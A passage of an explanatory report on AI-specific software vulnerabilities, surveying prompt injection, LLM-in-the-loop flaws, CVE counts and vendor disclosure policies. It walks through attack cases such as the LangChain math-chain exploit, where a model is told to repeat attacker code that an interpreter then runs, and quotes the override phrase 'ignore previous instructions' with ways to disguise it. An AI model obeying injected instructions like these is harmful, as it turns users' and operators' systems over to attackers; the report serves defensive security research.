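# Scarce Training Data on AI-System Vulnerabilities and the Delay in Testing LLM-Based Products

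## What makes a vulnerability specific to AI, and what testers learn from

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker read or change data, run code or stop a service without permission. Security testers try to find such flaws before attackers do, largely by learning from flaws found in earlier products. Public databases describe these earlier flaws. Testers study the descriptions, tool makers turn them into scanning rules, and language models are trained on them.

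Many products now contain a large language model (LLM), a machine-learning model trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. In these products, the LLM answers questions, writes database queries or decides which other program to run. Such products can fail in ways that older software cannot. Vulnerability databases hold few examples of these failures, so testers who learn from past cases may be slow to find them.

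### Where text enters an LLM-based product, and where damage happens

A shop's support assistant, for example, consists of a model and the software around it. The developer starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "help customers with their orders and discuss nothing else". When a customer asks a question, the program looks up related documents, such as help pages and past emails, and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also call tools, which are ordinary functions that search the order database, send an email or issue a refund. Each tool runs with certain permissions, perhaps the customer's own or those of the whole shop. The program then displays the answer, often as HTML in a browser.

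Prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that a language model treats as instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives inside a document, web page or email that the model processes. An attacker who can write to a product's document store can plant instructions that reach every user whose question retrieves them. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* demonstrates this with planted text that overrode a stored book preference and made the model return a title the attacker chose. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University also list web pages and tool results as suspect inputs.

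Prompt injection works because an LLM receives instructions and data in the same prompt, as NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains. A program that queries a database can send the command and the customer's data separately, so the data is never treated as a command. Filtering out suspicious phrases helps little. According to the Loyola Marymount University notes, an attacker can write "ignore previous instructions" in Irish, encode it in a format such as base64, or paraphrase it in any number of ways.

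The serious damage comes when the product acts on what the model wrote. In security analysis, a source is the point where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink is a sensitive operation that the data must not reach unchecked. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of sink in LLM-based products: an interpreter that runs generated code, a database that executes a generated query, a tool that performs an action, a page that renders the output, and a parser or dispatcher that determines what the output means.

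The harm from a prompt injection depends on where the product sends the model's output. *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in MITRE's public catalogue of weakness types, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual". The same trick might draw an offensive reply from a chatbot, or give the attacker control of a machine if the product feeds the output to a code interpreter. The product's permissions then limit how much damage the attacker can do. For agents, products in which the model chooses its own next steps, Lynch and Harang (2025) advise in *From Prompts to Pwns* being very careful about which tools the model can reach, because an attacker may control it.

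### Three classes of flaw

Some attacks target the model itself and can work even when the code around it has no faults. In evasion, the attacker alters an input until the model misjudges it, for instance by changing a malicious file so that a malware classifier lets it through. The other standard attacks, as defined in the Loyola Marymount University notes, are poisoning (tampering with the training data to plant a bias or a weakness), extraction (copying a proprietary model through systematic queries) and inversion (using such queries to infer what the training data looked like).

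An LLM-in-the-loop flaw is a weakness in the software around a language model that an attacker can exploit only through the model's output, decisions or choice of tools. Ma and colleagues coined the term in May 2026. Like weaknesses in the model itself, these flaws are AI-specific vulnerabilities because exploiting them depends on how a machine-learning model behaves.

Conventional flaws in AI software are ordinary bugs in products that contain a model. Ma and colleagues call them LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and give typical cases. Open WebUI, a chat interface, had a file-handling bug that an attacker could reach through ordinary API input (CVE-2024-7034). In LiteLLM, which passes requests on to many model providers, an attacker could use a request parameter to choose where the server sent its own network traffic (CVE-2024-6587). A tester could find either bug without knowing about prompt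 injection.

The public record of a flaw often does not show which class it belongs to. Earlier collections selected records by product, so any bug in an AI library counted as an AI vulnerability. Ma and colleagues instead had five experienced researchers find the attacker's entry point in each case, trace the exploit through model outputs, tool calls and program logic, and then decide whether the model was necessary. They excluded doubtful cases from the LLM-in-the-loop set, which included 41 of the 2,888 records.

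### How a model takes part in an exploit

Ma and colleagues describe three ways a vulnerability can be specific to AI. In the most direct, the model generates harmful code, formulas, database queries or shell commands that a later component runs. For example, an attacker could induce the document-chat agent in Langroid, a framework for building LLM agents, to put a malicious expression into one field of its query plan. The program then passed that field to an evaluation function in the pandas data library, which could let the attacker run arbitrary commands on the host machine (CVE-2025-46725).

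A model can also do harm when an attacker steers which tool it selects, what arguments it fills in, or whether it triggers a privileged action. One example is CVE-2025-5273 in mcp-markdownify-server, a set of file-conversion tools that a model can call.

Other vulnerabilities arise when ordinary code handles the model's output carelessly. CVE-2025-9141 is in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running language models. The parser reads the model's text to determine which tool the model is calling. ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, displayed HTML generated by the model with sanitisation switched off, so a script in that HTML could run in the user's browser (CVE-2024-3402).

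Most of these exploits end in code injection or cross-site scripting, which are decades old, but the attacker's input reaches the sink by a new route. In a classic injection, the attacker's string passes through the program more or less intact, and an analyst or a tool can follow it from variable to variable. An LLM on the route takes in one text and outputs another, which may not share a word with the first. A tool that tracks strings cannot follow the input past the model unless somebody has configured it to treat model output as attacker-controlled.

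### A contrasting pair

CVE-2024-11394 and CVE-2023-29374 are superficially similar. Each affects a well-known Python library for working with LLMs and lets an attacker run code. Their severity scores are 8.8 and 9.8 out of 10.

CVE-2024-11394 is a vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers, a library for loading and running models. Its official type is deserialisation of untrusted data, a weakness that researchers had studied extensively before LLMs existed. Deserialisation turns the bytes of a stored file back into live program objects, and some formats allow a file to specify code that runs during this step. The attacker prepares a malicious model file for Trax, another machine-learning library. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Trax Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024), the victim has to open a malicious file or page; Transformers then fails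 to validate the data, and the attacker's code runs with the victim's rights. Ma and colleagues count this as a conventional flaw because the exploit happens while the model is loading and requires neither inference (running the model on an input) nor output.

CVE-2023-29374 concerns LangChain, a library that connects LLMs to other software. Its math chain let people put mathematical questions in plain words, and NVIDIA describes the intended sequence:

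1. A user asks, for example, for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers.
2. The chain wraps the question in a prompt template and sends it to the model.
3. The model writes Python code that computes the answer.
4. The chain passes the code to a Python interpreter, which runs it.

The attacker changes only the question, telling the model to repeat a given piece of code exactly. The model complies, and the interpreter runs the code. NVIDIA's demonstration listed the contents of a file, but nearly any other Python code would have worked. Whoever typed the question could choose what the interpreter ran, because the template did not keep the model to mathematics as the designers had assumed.

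The LangChain exploit needs a model to work, while the Transformers exploit works the same without one. The wording of the LangChain attack also depends on the model. NVIDIA used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and expected other models to need slightly different prompts. Yet a reviewer could have found the LangChain flaw without running any model, by reading the code on the assumption that model output may be hostile. The same assumption exposes two other LangChain flaws that NVIDIA reported. In one chain, an attacker could choose the address of a web request that the server made, and in the other, an attacker could choose the SQL that the database ran.

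### How a finding becomes a public record

Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the supplier and asks for a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID. The CVE programme began in 1999, and the US non-profit MITRE maintains it with government sponsorship (NIST, *CVEs and the NVD Process*). Software suppliers, research groups, bug-bounty companies and other organisations have authority to assign IDs within an agreed scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gave the first opportunity to assign an ID to the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier itself. If the supplier has no such authority and will not ask for an ID, the discoverer can request one from MITRE. Whoever assigns the ID must first judge that the report describes a vulnerability, meaning one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality,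 integrity or availability. The resulting CVE record contains a number, a short description, the affected product and some references.

Within about an hour, the record also appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. For some records, NIST adds a severity score, machine-readable product names and a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CVE record describes one flaw in particular products, whereas a CWE entry describes a kind of mistake. The entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, joined the catalogue only in November 2024. It contains a definition, possible consequences, countermeasures, sample code, detection methods and selected real cases.

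NIST aimed to complete every record this way until 15 April 2026, when it dropped that goal after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises flaws with known exploitation, software that the federal government uses, and critical software. NIST completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, while new disclosures in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026). NIST may therefore never add a type to the record of a flaw in a small LLM library, so anyone who searches by type has to rely on what the assigning organisation filled in.

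Developers often find these records in a database that the code-hosting company GitHub maintains. It draws on the NVD, databases for particular programming languages, and reports that developers file on GitHub. GitHub's staff review some of the advisories and link each of these to a software package. Others come straight from the NVD feed without review.

According to NVIDIA, a third party publicly reported the LangChain flaw on 30 January 2023, two more reports followed in February, and NVIDIA requested a CVE ID at the end of March. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), appeared on 5 April, 65 days after the first report, with "n/a" in the fields for vendor, product and weakness type. Its one-sentence description mentioned LangChain and prompt injection, but a program that reads only the structured fields would have missed both. GitHub's *LangChain vulnerable to code injection*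 (2023), an advisory with the same date, gives the package name and two weakness types, injection and code injection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a weakness type and a severity score to the official record in February 2025. All of these types would also fit a web form that passes its input to an interpreter, so none of them shows that a model was involved.

Conventional flaws are not always handled better. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and discloses vulnerabilities, reported the Transformers flaw on 13 September 2024. The vendor rejected the report a month later, and the advisory came out on 19 November, 67 days after the flaw was reported.

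### From the record to the learner

Researchers build a vulnerability dataset by collecting records from several databases, removing duplicates and following links to the code change that fixed each flaw. Ma and colleagues started with 550 records from the NVD, 1,489 from GitHub's database and 1,751 from the Open Source Vulnerabilities database, which came to 2,888 after merging. Such datasets can then enter a training corpus, the text, code and examples from which a model learns. Every step adds delay, and each dataset has a cutoff date. CVE-Bench, a set of 509 vulnerabilities for evaluating automatic repair, covers 2008 to 2022, so it ends before anyone had publicly reported the LangChain flaw.

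Language models, rule-based scanners and people all learn from this path, but some need it more than others. It gives a language model labelled examples, mainly pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. A model also learns from the rest of the public web. Its training corpus may include NVIDIA's article, the discussions on LangChain's GitHub page and university course notes, so it can learn what prompt injection is without any CVE records. Its training does not cover anything that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which the corpus effectively ends.

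Scanners depend on the path most. A dependency scanner compares the packages in a project with a list of advisories. GitHub's scanner, Dependabot, raises alerts only for advisories that GitHub has reviewed, so a real flaw with an unreviewed advisory triggers no alert. Another type of scanner searches source code for dangerous routes from source to sink. Its developers have to specify those sources and sinks based on flaws they know about. MITRE lists tool developers among the intended readers of its CWE entries, along with penetration testers and educators.

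People need the fewest examples. Someone who understands the math chain case can look for the same pattern wherever a program acts on model output. But they have to find the case first, which is hard when its record lists the type as "n/a".

### Three links that need separate evidence

The claim that scarce data delays the testing of LLM-based products depends on three linked premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

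The number of recorded AI vulnerabilities depends heavily on the definition. There are thousands of records if every flaw in an AI product counts, but only a few dozen if the flaw must require a model.

A fair test of whether having few earlier examples makes testers worse would keep the type of flaw constant and vary how many examples the testers had seen. A low success rate on AI-specific flaws would not establish this, because the flaws may be harder in themselves. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, and a repair has to stop the attack without breaking the feature that the model provides. The LangChain case suggests the opposite, since its three public reports came within 18 days of one another in early 2023, when finders had almost no earlier records of this type to learn from.

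New products may well go untested for months, but that does not show that scarce vulnerability data causes the delay. Even with a full database, the same delay would occur if suppliers released products faster than they tested them, skilled testers were in short supply, or vendors did not accept reports as vulnerabilities. With LangChain, the finders were quick but the repair was slow, and NVIDIA gives the lack of an immediate fix as one of its reasons for requesting a CVE ID.

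## Database counts: how many recorded vulnerabilities involve a model

The strictest count of recorded flaws that need a language model is 41. To get it, Ma and colleagues searched three vulnerability databases for the names of all 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays security researchers for flaws in AI and machine-learning software. To avoid chance matches, they searched only the fields that identify the affected product, not the free-text descriptions. The search returned 2,888 records, which five reviewers examined by hand.

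Almost all of those records, 2,772, were unrelated to language models, since huntr's list ranges from deep-learning frameworks to basic computing software. Of the other 116, 75 described conventional flaws in LLM software and 41 described LLM-in-the-loop flaws. The 41 LLM-in-the-loop records make up 1.4% of all the records but 35% of those related to LLMs.

LLMSCBench, an earlier dataset, shows the same pattern. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), which shares several authors with the later census, introduced it. The dataset covers 3,859 applications that use LLMs, 109,211 models, 2,474 datasets and 8,862 software libraries, along with the known risks in each part. It lists 1,229 vulnerabilities, the earliest from 2008, long before anyone built products on LLMs. Ma and colleagues checked them and found that only 11, or 0.9%, needed a model.

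### The 41 flaws by type and severity

In 20 of the 41 cases, the product runs code or an expression that the model wrote. Seven involve a generated database query, seven a tool action, four the unsafe display of model output, and three a parser or dispatcher that mishandles that output. Three years of records (2023 to 2025) therefore provide four cases of unsafe display to learn from.

The official weakness types are familiar, and four kinds of injection (code, SQL, command and general) account for 65.9% of the 41. Path traversal, cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and resource exhaustion are more prominent among the conventional flaws in LLM software, much as they are in software without a model.

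Just over half of the 41 flaws (51.2%) are rated critical, the highest severity band. Ma and colleagues report that this is a larger share than among conventional flaws, but their paper gives two sets of figures for the difference. The abstract gives 15.5 percentage points over conventional flaws in LLM software and 30.3 over those in other software, while the analysis gives 28.8 and 35.1. One would expect a larger share from the mix of types, since almost half of the cases end with the attacker's code running on someone else's machine.

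### Looser definitions of an LLM-specific flaw

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a much higher share in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They searched GitHub for popular, actively maintained projects with terms such as "LLM", "agent" and "RAG", then checked by hand whether each one supported building or running LLM systems. For the 567 that did, they collected 4,157 reports from vulnerability databases, huntr and four security companies. They discarded duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which left 597 reports to label. Of these, 529 reports from 77 projects had enough detail and clearly belonged to the LLM supply chain.

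The first two authors independently labelled a tenth of the reports. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.91 on a second batch, after a training session and some changes to the definitions, which suggests that even security researchers need practice and a written rule to sort these flaws consistently.

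Wang and colleagues classed 98 of the 529 flaws (18.5%) as specific to LLMs, but more than half of the 98 involve mishandling resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. The most common problem in that group is unsafe deserialisation while a model loads, which Ma and colleagues treat as conventional. The closest match to an LLM-in-the-loop flaw is a failure to validate generated output, which accounts for 24 of the 529 flaws (4.5%). This is still about three times the share in the huntr census, probably because Wang and colleagues removed unrelated projects and older flaws before calculating percentages.

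Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the text of GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 matches. They checked the affected packages manually and excluded 35 advisories about software unrelated to LLMs. From the remaining 260, they drew a random sample of 100 and labelled each using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risk categories from the security non-profit OWASP.

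In the sample of 100 advisories, 18% had the label prompt injection, 20% excessive agency (a model having more autonomy or wider permissions than is safe), and 44% supply-chain risk. Since 37% had several labels, adding these figures would count some flaws more than once. Because the sample is small, the true share for prompt injection could be several points higher or lower.

These labels describe how a product is exposed, so a flaw can receive one even if exploiting it doesn't require a model. Shifat and colleagues give the example of an advisory for spacy-llm, a library for using LLMs in text processing. Its official type is code injection, and they argue that this label misses the route through prompt templates and generated content. But the flaw is a template injection, in which an attacker can make the program that fills in a template run their code. That can happen before any model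 receives the prompt, so the advisory might fail Ma and colleagues' test.

Both teams found the same gap in the records. GitHub's advisories have fields for the package, severity, affected versions and weakness type, but none for whether a language model plays a part. Shifat and colleagues had to read package documentation to find out. They found no new kind of coding weakness specific to LLMs. MITRE likewise notes in its weakness catalogue that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses common to most kinds of software.

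### Counts across the whole CVE list

Searching by product or package misses flaws in products that nobody thought to search for. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) avoids this by classifying about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. It uses a multi-agent system in which an actor agent proposes an answer and a critic agent challenges it. The system labels each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or "adversarial AI", meaning a type of attack listed in NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

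About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were traditional flaws (1.05% of all records), and one third were adversarial (0.52%, or roughly 670). The adversarial records covered NIST's taxonomy unevenly, and Maugeri asks for more research and more detailed reporting on the underrepresented categories.

Part of the difference between 670 adversarial records and 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws comes from what each study counted. Maugeri's count includes commercial products and models other than LLMs, such as image classifiers, whereas Ma and colleagues looked only at components on huntr's list and left out doubtful cases. Classification error could account for much of the rest, because a small error rate has a large effect on the count when a category is this rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary record in 400 as adversarial, it would produce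 about 320 false cases, nearly half of the 670.

Ma and colleagues also concluded that nobody could reliably automate this decision. Their reviewers read demonstration exploits, discussions and code changes as well as the descriptions. Maugeri recommends that future work also use full advisory texts and other outside sources. The figure of 670 is best taken as a rough estimate, and 41 as a minimum for a limited set of products.

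*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI research group, uses the widest definition of an AI vulnerability. It counts 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's 48,164, and 6,086 since 2018. The researchers filtered records by keyword and then had an LLM verify each match.

Just over half of this total (51.4%) concerns graphics processors and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers, where the usual problem is memory corruption. Such a flaw can seriously affect an AI company, but an attacker does not need a model to exploit it, and a computer used for games or film editing may have the same driver. LLM tools and applications account for 1,243 records, about a fifth of the total. The subcategories overlap, so one record may appear in several.

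TrendAI's figures also appear to include classification errors. The report lists 102 flaws in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to files, databases and other tools. It dates 95 of them to 2025 and none to 2024, which leaves seven from 2023 or earlier. Anthropic didn't release the protocol until November 2024, so those seven were probably misclassified.

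*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 24 MCP flaws disclosed up to February 2026, a very different total for the same kind of product. The researchers validated each flaw and rated 87.5% of them high or critical, whereas Girnus and colleagues report 38.2% for theirs. Part of the gap in severity arises because TrendAI's denominator includes records with no severity score, which make up nearly half of its AI records.

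### Records with the prompt-injection tag

In principle, prompt injection vulnerabilities can be counted without a classifier or reviewers, because records can be tagged with CWE-1427, the catalogue entry for prompt injection. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on the vulnerability site of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 records with this tag on 6 December 2026. The entry was then just over two years old.

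One clear example among the 32 concerns LangAlpha, an agent that reads web pages and can run shell commands without a person's approval (CVE-2026-109440). An attacker who planted instructions on a page could run code in the agent's workspace and steal stored secrets. Another concerns Amazon's Kiro Web, a hosted coding environment (CVE-2026-136267). Its description names five models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, with which the attack may work. This helps testers, who would otherwise have to discover by trial that the choice of model matters.

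At least two other records appear to have the wrong tag. IBM used CWE-1427 for a flaw in its IBM i operating system, where a program calls a library without specifying exactly where to find it (CVE-2026-124158). Johnson Controls used it for a flaw that lets an attacker make an installer load the wrong file (CVE-2026-106020). Neither flaw involves a prompt. Both companies probably added a digit by mistake to CWE-427, which covers programs that search for files in places an attacker can control. The total is small enough that these two records make up 6% of it.

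The tag also misses many relevant flaws. According to the entry's guidance, a different type may be more suitable when the main problem is a prompt built from an untrusted third-party source, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. Some organisations use CWE-1427 for these cases anyway, including the one that recorded the LangAlpha flaw. An organisation may also assign only the type that describes the final damage, such as code injection, as happened with the LangChain flaw. A scanner developer or dataset builder who searches by this tag alone would therefore collect an incomplete set with a small share of irrelevant entries.

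### Why the percentages differ

The studies differ both in what they count and in what they divide it by.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Flaws that an attacker can exploit only through an LLM | 2,888 records for 230 components on huntr | 41 (1.4%) |
| Ma and colleagues | The same | The 116 of those records related to LLMs | 41 (35%) |
| Ma and colleagues, checking LLMSCBench | The same | 1,229 flaws in LLM applications and their components | 11 (0.9%) |
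| Wang and colleagues | Failures to validate generated output | 529 flaws in 77 LLM projects | 24 (4.5%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The above, plus mishandled model files, prompt templates and datasets, and other LLM-specific causes | The same 529 flaws | 98 (18.5%) |
| Shifat and colleagues | Exposure to prompt injection | A sample of 100 GitHub advisories on LLM-related packages | 18 (18%) |
| Maugeri | Attacks in NIST's adversarial AI taxonomy | About 128,000 CVE records, 2021 to 2025 | About 670 (0.52%) |
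| Maugeri | The above, plus traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | The same CVE records | About 2,000 (1.57%) |
| Girnus and colleagues | Any flaw affecting AI software or hardware, including graphics drivers | 48,164 CVE records from 2025 | 2,130 (4.42%) |
| CIRCL | Records with the CWE-1427 tag | No fixed set | 32 |

The two percentages for the huntr census describe the same 41 flaws but differ by a factor of 25 because they use different denominators. The lower one indicates how rarely a model-dependent case would appear if someone trained a model on every recorded flaw in AI components. The higher one suggests how often a tester of LLM software might expect to find such a case in past records for similar products.

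The share also depends on the definition, even when the records stay the same. In the supply-chain study, it rises from 4.5% to 18.5% when mishandled resources and the other LLM-specific causes are also counted. Two counts cover the whole CVE list. TrendAI's yearly figures for 2021 to 2024 add up to 2.8% of all records, while Maugeri's figure for a similar period is 1.57%. Hardware probably explains much of this gap.

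For someone learning from examples, the number of flaws matters more than the percentage. The two manual reviews found 41 and 24 flaws that depend on a model's output. These sets probably overlap, because both teams relied on huntr and the same public databases. A tester could read all the cases in a few days, but they are very little data for training a detector, especially since some types have only three or four cases.

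### What the counts leave out

These counts cover only published records, and many flaws never get one. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage from a model can look like vulnerabilities without fitting the CVE definition. Vendors may not invite such reports either. Of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), only 18% explicitly mention AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies. A low count is therefore weak evidence of how common these flaws are in the products people use.

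The flaws that reach the databases are unlikely to be typical. Someone who finds a way to run code on the server has good reason to request a CVE ID, but someone who finds a prompt injection that makes a chatbot say something rude may not bother. This would raise the proportion of critical flaws among the 41 even if most model-dependent flaws were minor. Some milder flaws are recorded, such as a medium-severity one, tagged CWE-1427, in which a monitoring product's chat assistant could be made to reveal its system prompt (CVE-2026-126767).

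Bug-bounty programmes probably add to this effect, because they reward serious findings. Girnus and colleagues report that 8 of the 35 AI flaws (23%) submitted through Zero Day Initiative were critical, about twice the 11.1% rate among AI records with a severity score. In the supply-chain study, 348 of the 529 flaws came from huntr. Ma and colleagues also chose their components from huntr's list and acknowledge that they may have missed components from other sources.

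All the studies that examined flaws by hand relied mainly on open-source projects, where reviewers can read the code and the repair. When a company fixes a prompt injection in its own hosted assistant, reviewers may have neither to read. Girnus and colleagues suspect that Western databases also underrepresent Chinese AI products, since Tencent accounted for 8 of the 35 submissions to Zero Day Initiative.

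Counting records also gives every flaw equal weight, however many people run the affected software. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 LLM services that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. Three projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. A flaw in one of these projects could matter more than dozens in obscure libraries.

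### Whether the share is rising

On the broadest definition, AI's share of CVE records rose from about 1% a year in 2018 to 2020 to between 2.1% and 2.5% in 2021 to 2023, 3.87% in 2024 and 4.42% in 2025, according to TrendAI. In 2025, AI-related records grew by 34.6%, compared with 17.9% for all records. Records for LLM tools and applications rose from 419 to 756, and those for agents from 74 to 263.

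More records may mean only that more people are looking for vulnerabilities. In 2021 the number of AI-related records almost tripled, from 194 to 539, and Girnus and colleagues attribute the jump to Google's security audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. They consider the growth since 2024 more broadly based because it extends across many products, but it also coincided with greater interest from bug hunters. In 2025 the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin included a category for AI infrastructure for the first time.

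The rise in the AI-related share of records may have reversed in 2026, although the number of AI-related records has probably continued to grow. Girnus and colleagues forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 such records for the year and thought that the share could exceed 5%. But total disclosures had already passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 figure. Even 3,600 AI-related records would be less than 3.6% of that total, and a 5% share would require more than 5,000.

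AI is part of the reason for the larger total. At a July 2026 forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, Alec Summers of MITRE described concern that AI tools were increasing the volume of reported vulnerabilities (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026*, 2026). If these tools mostly find conventional flaws, the share of model-dependent ones will shrink even as their number grows. A language model trained on the newest records would then have more examples of prompt injection to learn from, but they would make up a smaller share of its training data.

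There is little evidence of a rise in model-dependent flaws alone. Maugeri saw more disclosures with adversarial implications from 2024 onwards. The number of records tagged CWE-1427 has also grown. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on another vulnerability site, listed 19 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL listed 32 in early December. The two sites may collect records slightly differently, but both draw on the official CVE list, and the growth would disappear only if 13 of CIRCL's entries were artefacts.

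A few active organisations can produce much of an increase this small. Three researchers, Noy Pearl, Michael Sromin and Ophir Dror, found both the LangAlpha flaw and a similar one in MoviePilot, a media manager whose agent could run system commands (CVE-2026-77931). The security company VulnCheck assigned both CVE IDs and tagged both flaws CWE-1427. If it had chosen the older tag for command injection, neither would have appeared in the count.

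## Disclosure rules: why many AI flaws never get a public record

Before a flaw can appear in a vulnerability database, someone has to report it, the vendor usually has to accept it as a security problem, and a numbering authority (an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs) has to publish a record. A finding about a model's behaviour can be dropped at any of these steps. Even a published record may have no weakness type, or one that doesn't show the model's part in the flaw.

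### Vendors with no channel, or no rule for AI

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (also published as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*), examined how 264 companies handle vulnerability reports from outsiders. They chose the companies from lists of AI products by the market-research firm Gartner, to avoid firms that merely advertise AI. They then searched company websites, bug-bounty platforms and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts.

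Piao and colleagues found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the companies (36%). Data-science and machine-learning platforms lacked one most often, at 68%, compared with 8% of model providers. The researchers note that many of these platforms are harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot, so the missing channels may matter less than the percentage suggests.

If a vendor doesn't respond, whoever found the flaw can ask MITRE for a CVE ID, but whoever assigns the ID then has to judge the flaw without access to what the vendor knows about the product. According to the CVE Program's notes from its July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that authorities of last resort may have to make decisions with incomplete technical information.

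Another 115 companies (44%) accept reports but do not mention AI in their policies. Someone who finds a prompt injection in one of their products cannot tell in advance whether the company will treat it as a security flaw. Only 48 companies (18%) mention AI explicitly, and what they accept depends on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
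| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors readily accept findings they can describe in traditional terms, such as one customer accessing another's data. They also accept reports of model extraction, probably because it threatens their intellectual property. They are least willing to accept reports of hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules).

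The 71% figure for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions, and one more exclusion would lower it to 67%. It also leaves out every vendor that does not address prompt injection. At most ten of the 264 companies (4%) explicitly accept reports of it.

Low rewards do not seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public information on rewards for AI flaws, 20 use the same pay scale as for other flaws, nine pay more and four pay less.

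Atlassian treats any AI issue it has not listed as ineligible, so someone who discovers a new kind of attack may have no category to report it under. Hugging Face, by contrast, says its list is not exhaustive and invites reports of new threats.

Most of these policies are recent. The earliest change Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty programme. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. The researchers compared the policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic papers, and concluded that vendors had lagged behind both.

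### Why vendors turn findings away

Vendors most often excluded AI findings for lack of a demonstrable security impact (eight cases) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Other reasons were that the behaviour did not reproduce reliably (five), that the risk was low (four) and that no patch was possible (two). Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible.

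Flaws that depend on a model are particularly hard to reproduce. A conventional exploit usually works the same way each time against the same version, but a model may refuse a malicious request nine times and comply on the tenth. In its entry for prompt injection, MITRE therefore recommends running each test several times, and testing again whenever the model or its weights change. A vendor that tries the attack only once, or tries it after updating the model, may reject a genuine report.

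The CVE rules require only "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. A finder who records the model version, the exact input and the number of successful attempts has a better chance of meeting that standard than one who sends a single screenshot. The CVE Program sets no minimum success rate, so each authority must decide whether, say, three successes in twenty attempts are enough.

### The CVE rules on model behaviour

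The rules that took effect on 25 August 2026 mention AI only once, in a provision that an authority must not base its decision solely on the type of technology. The provision's examples include cloud services, AI and machine learning. The 2024 version had the same provision. An authority therefore cannot refuse an ID just because the affected product contains a model, but it can refuse on other grounds.

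One reason an AI flaw may not get a public record is that it has no security impact. A condition should not count as a vulnerability unless it gives an attacker more access, makes a system less available or violates a security policy in some other way. MITRE's own example of prompt injection might fail this test. In it, an application explains the difference between two weakness types, and an attacker adds an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. The application has the weakness and the attack works, but nobody gains access to anything. If the same application could read private files, an attacker might steal data through the same weakness, and the case for an ID would be much stronger.

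The rules also limit which bypasses of protective filters count as vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, getting past a detection system did not normally count unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The 2026 version excludes bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The rule does not name jailbreaks or prompt filters, but an authority could easily apply it to them, since no known filter catches every malicious phrasing. The exclusion would not cover what happens after the bypass. If a server then runs the model's output without any check, the unchecked execution is a separate flaw.

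### Hosted services that vendors fix themselves

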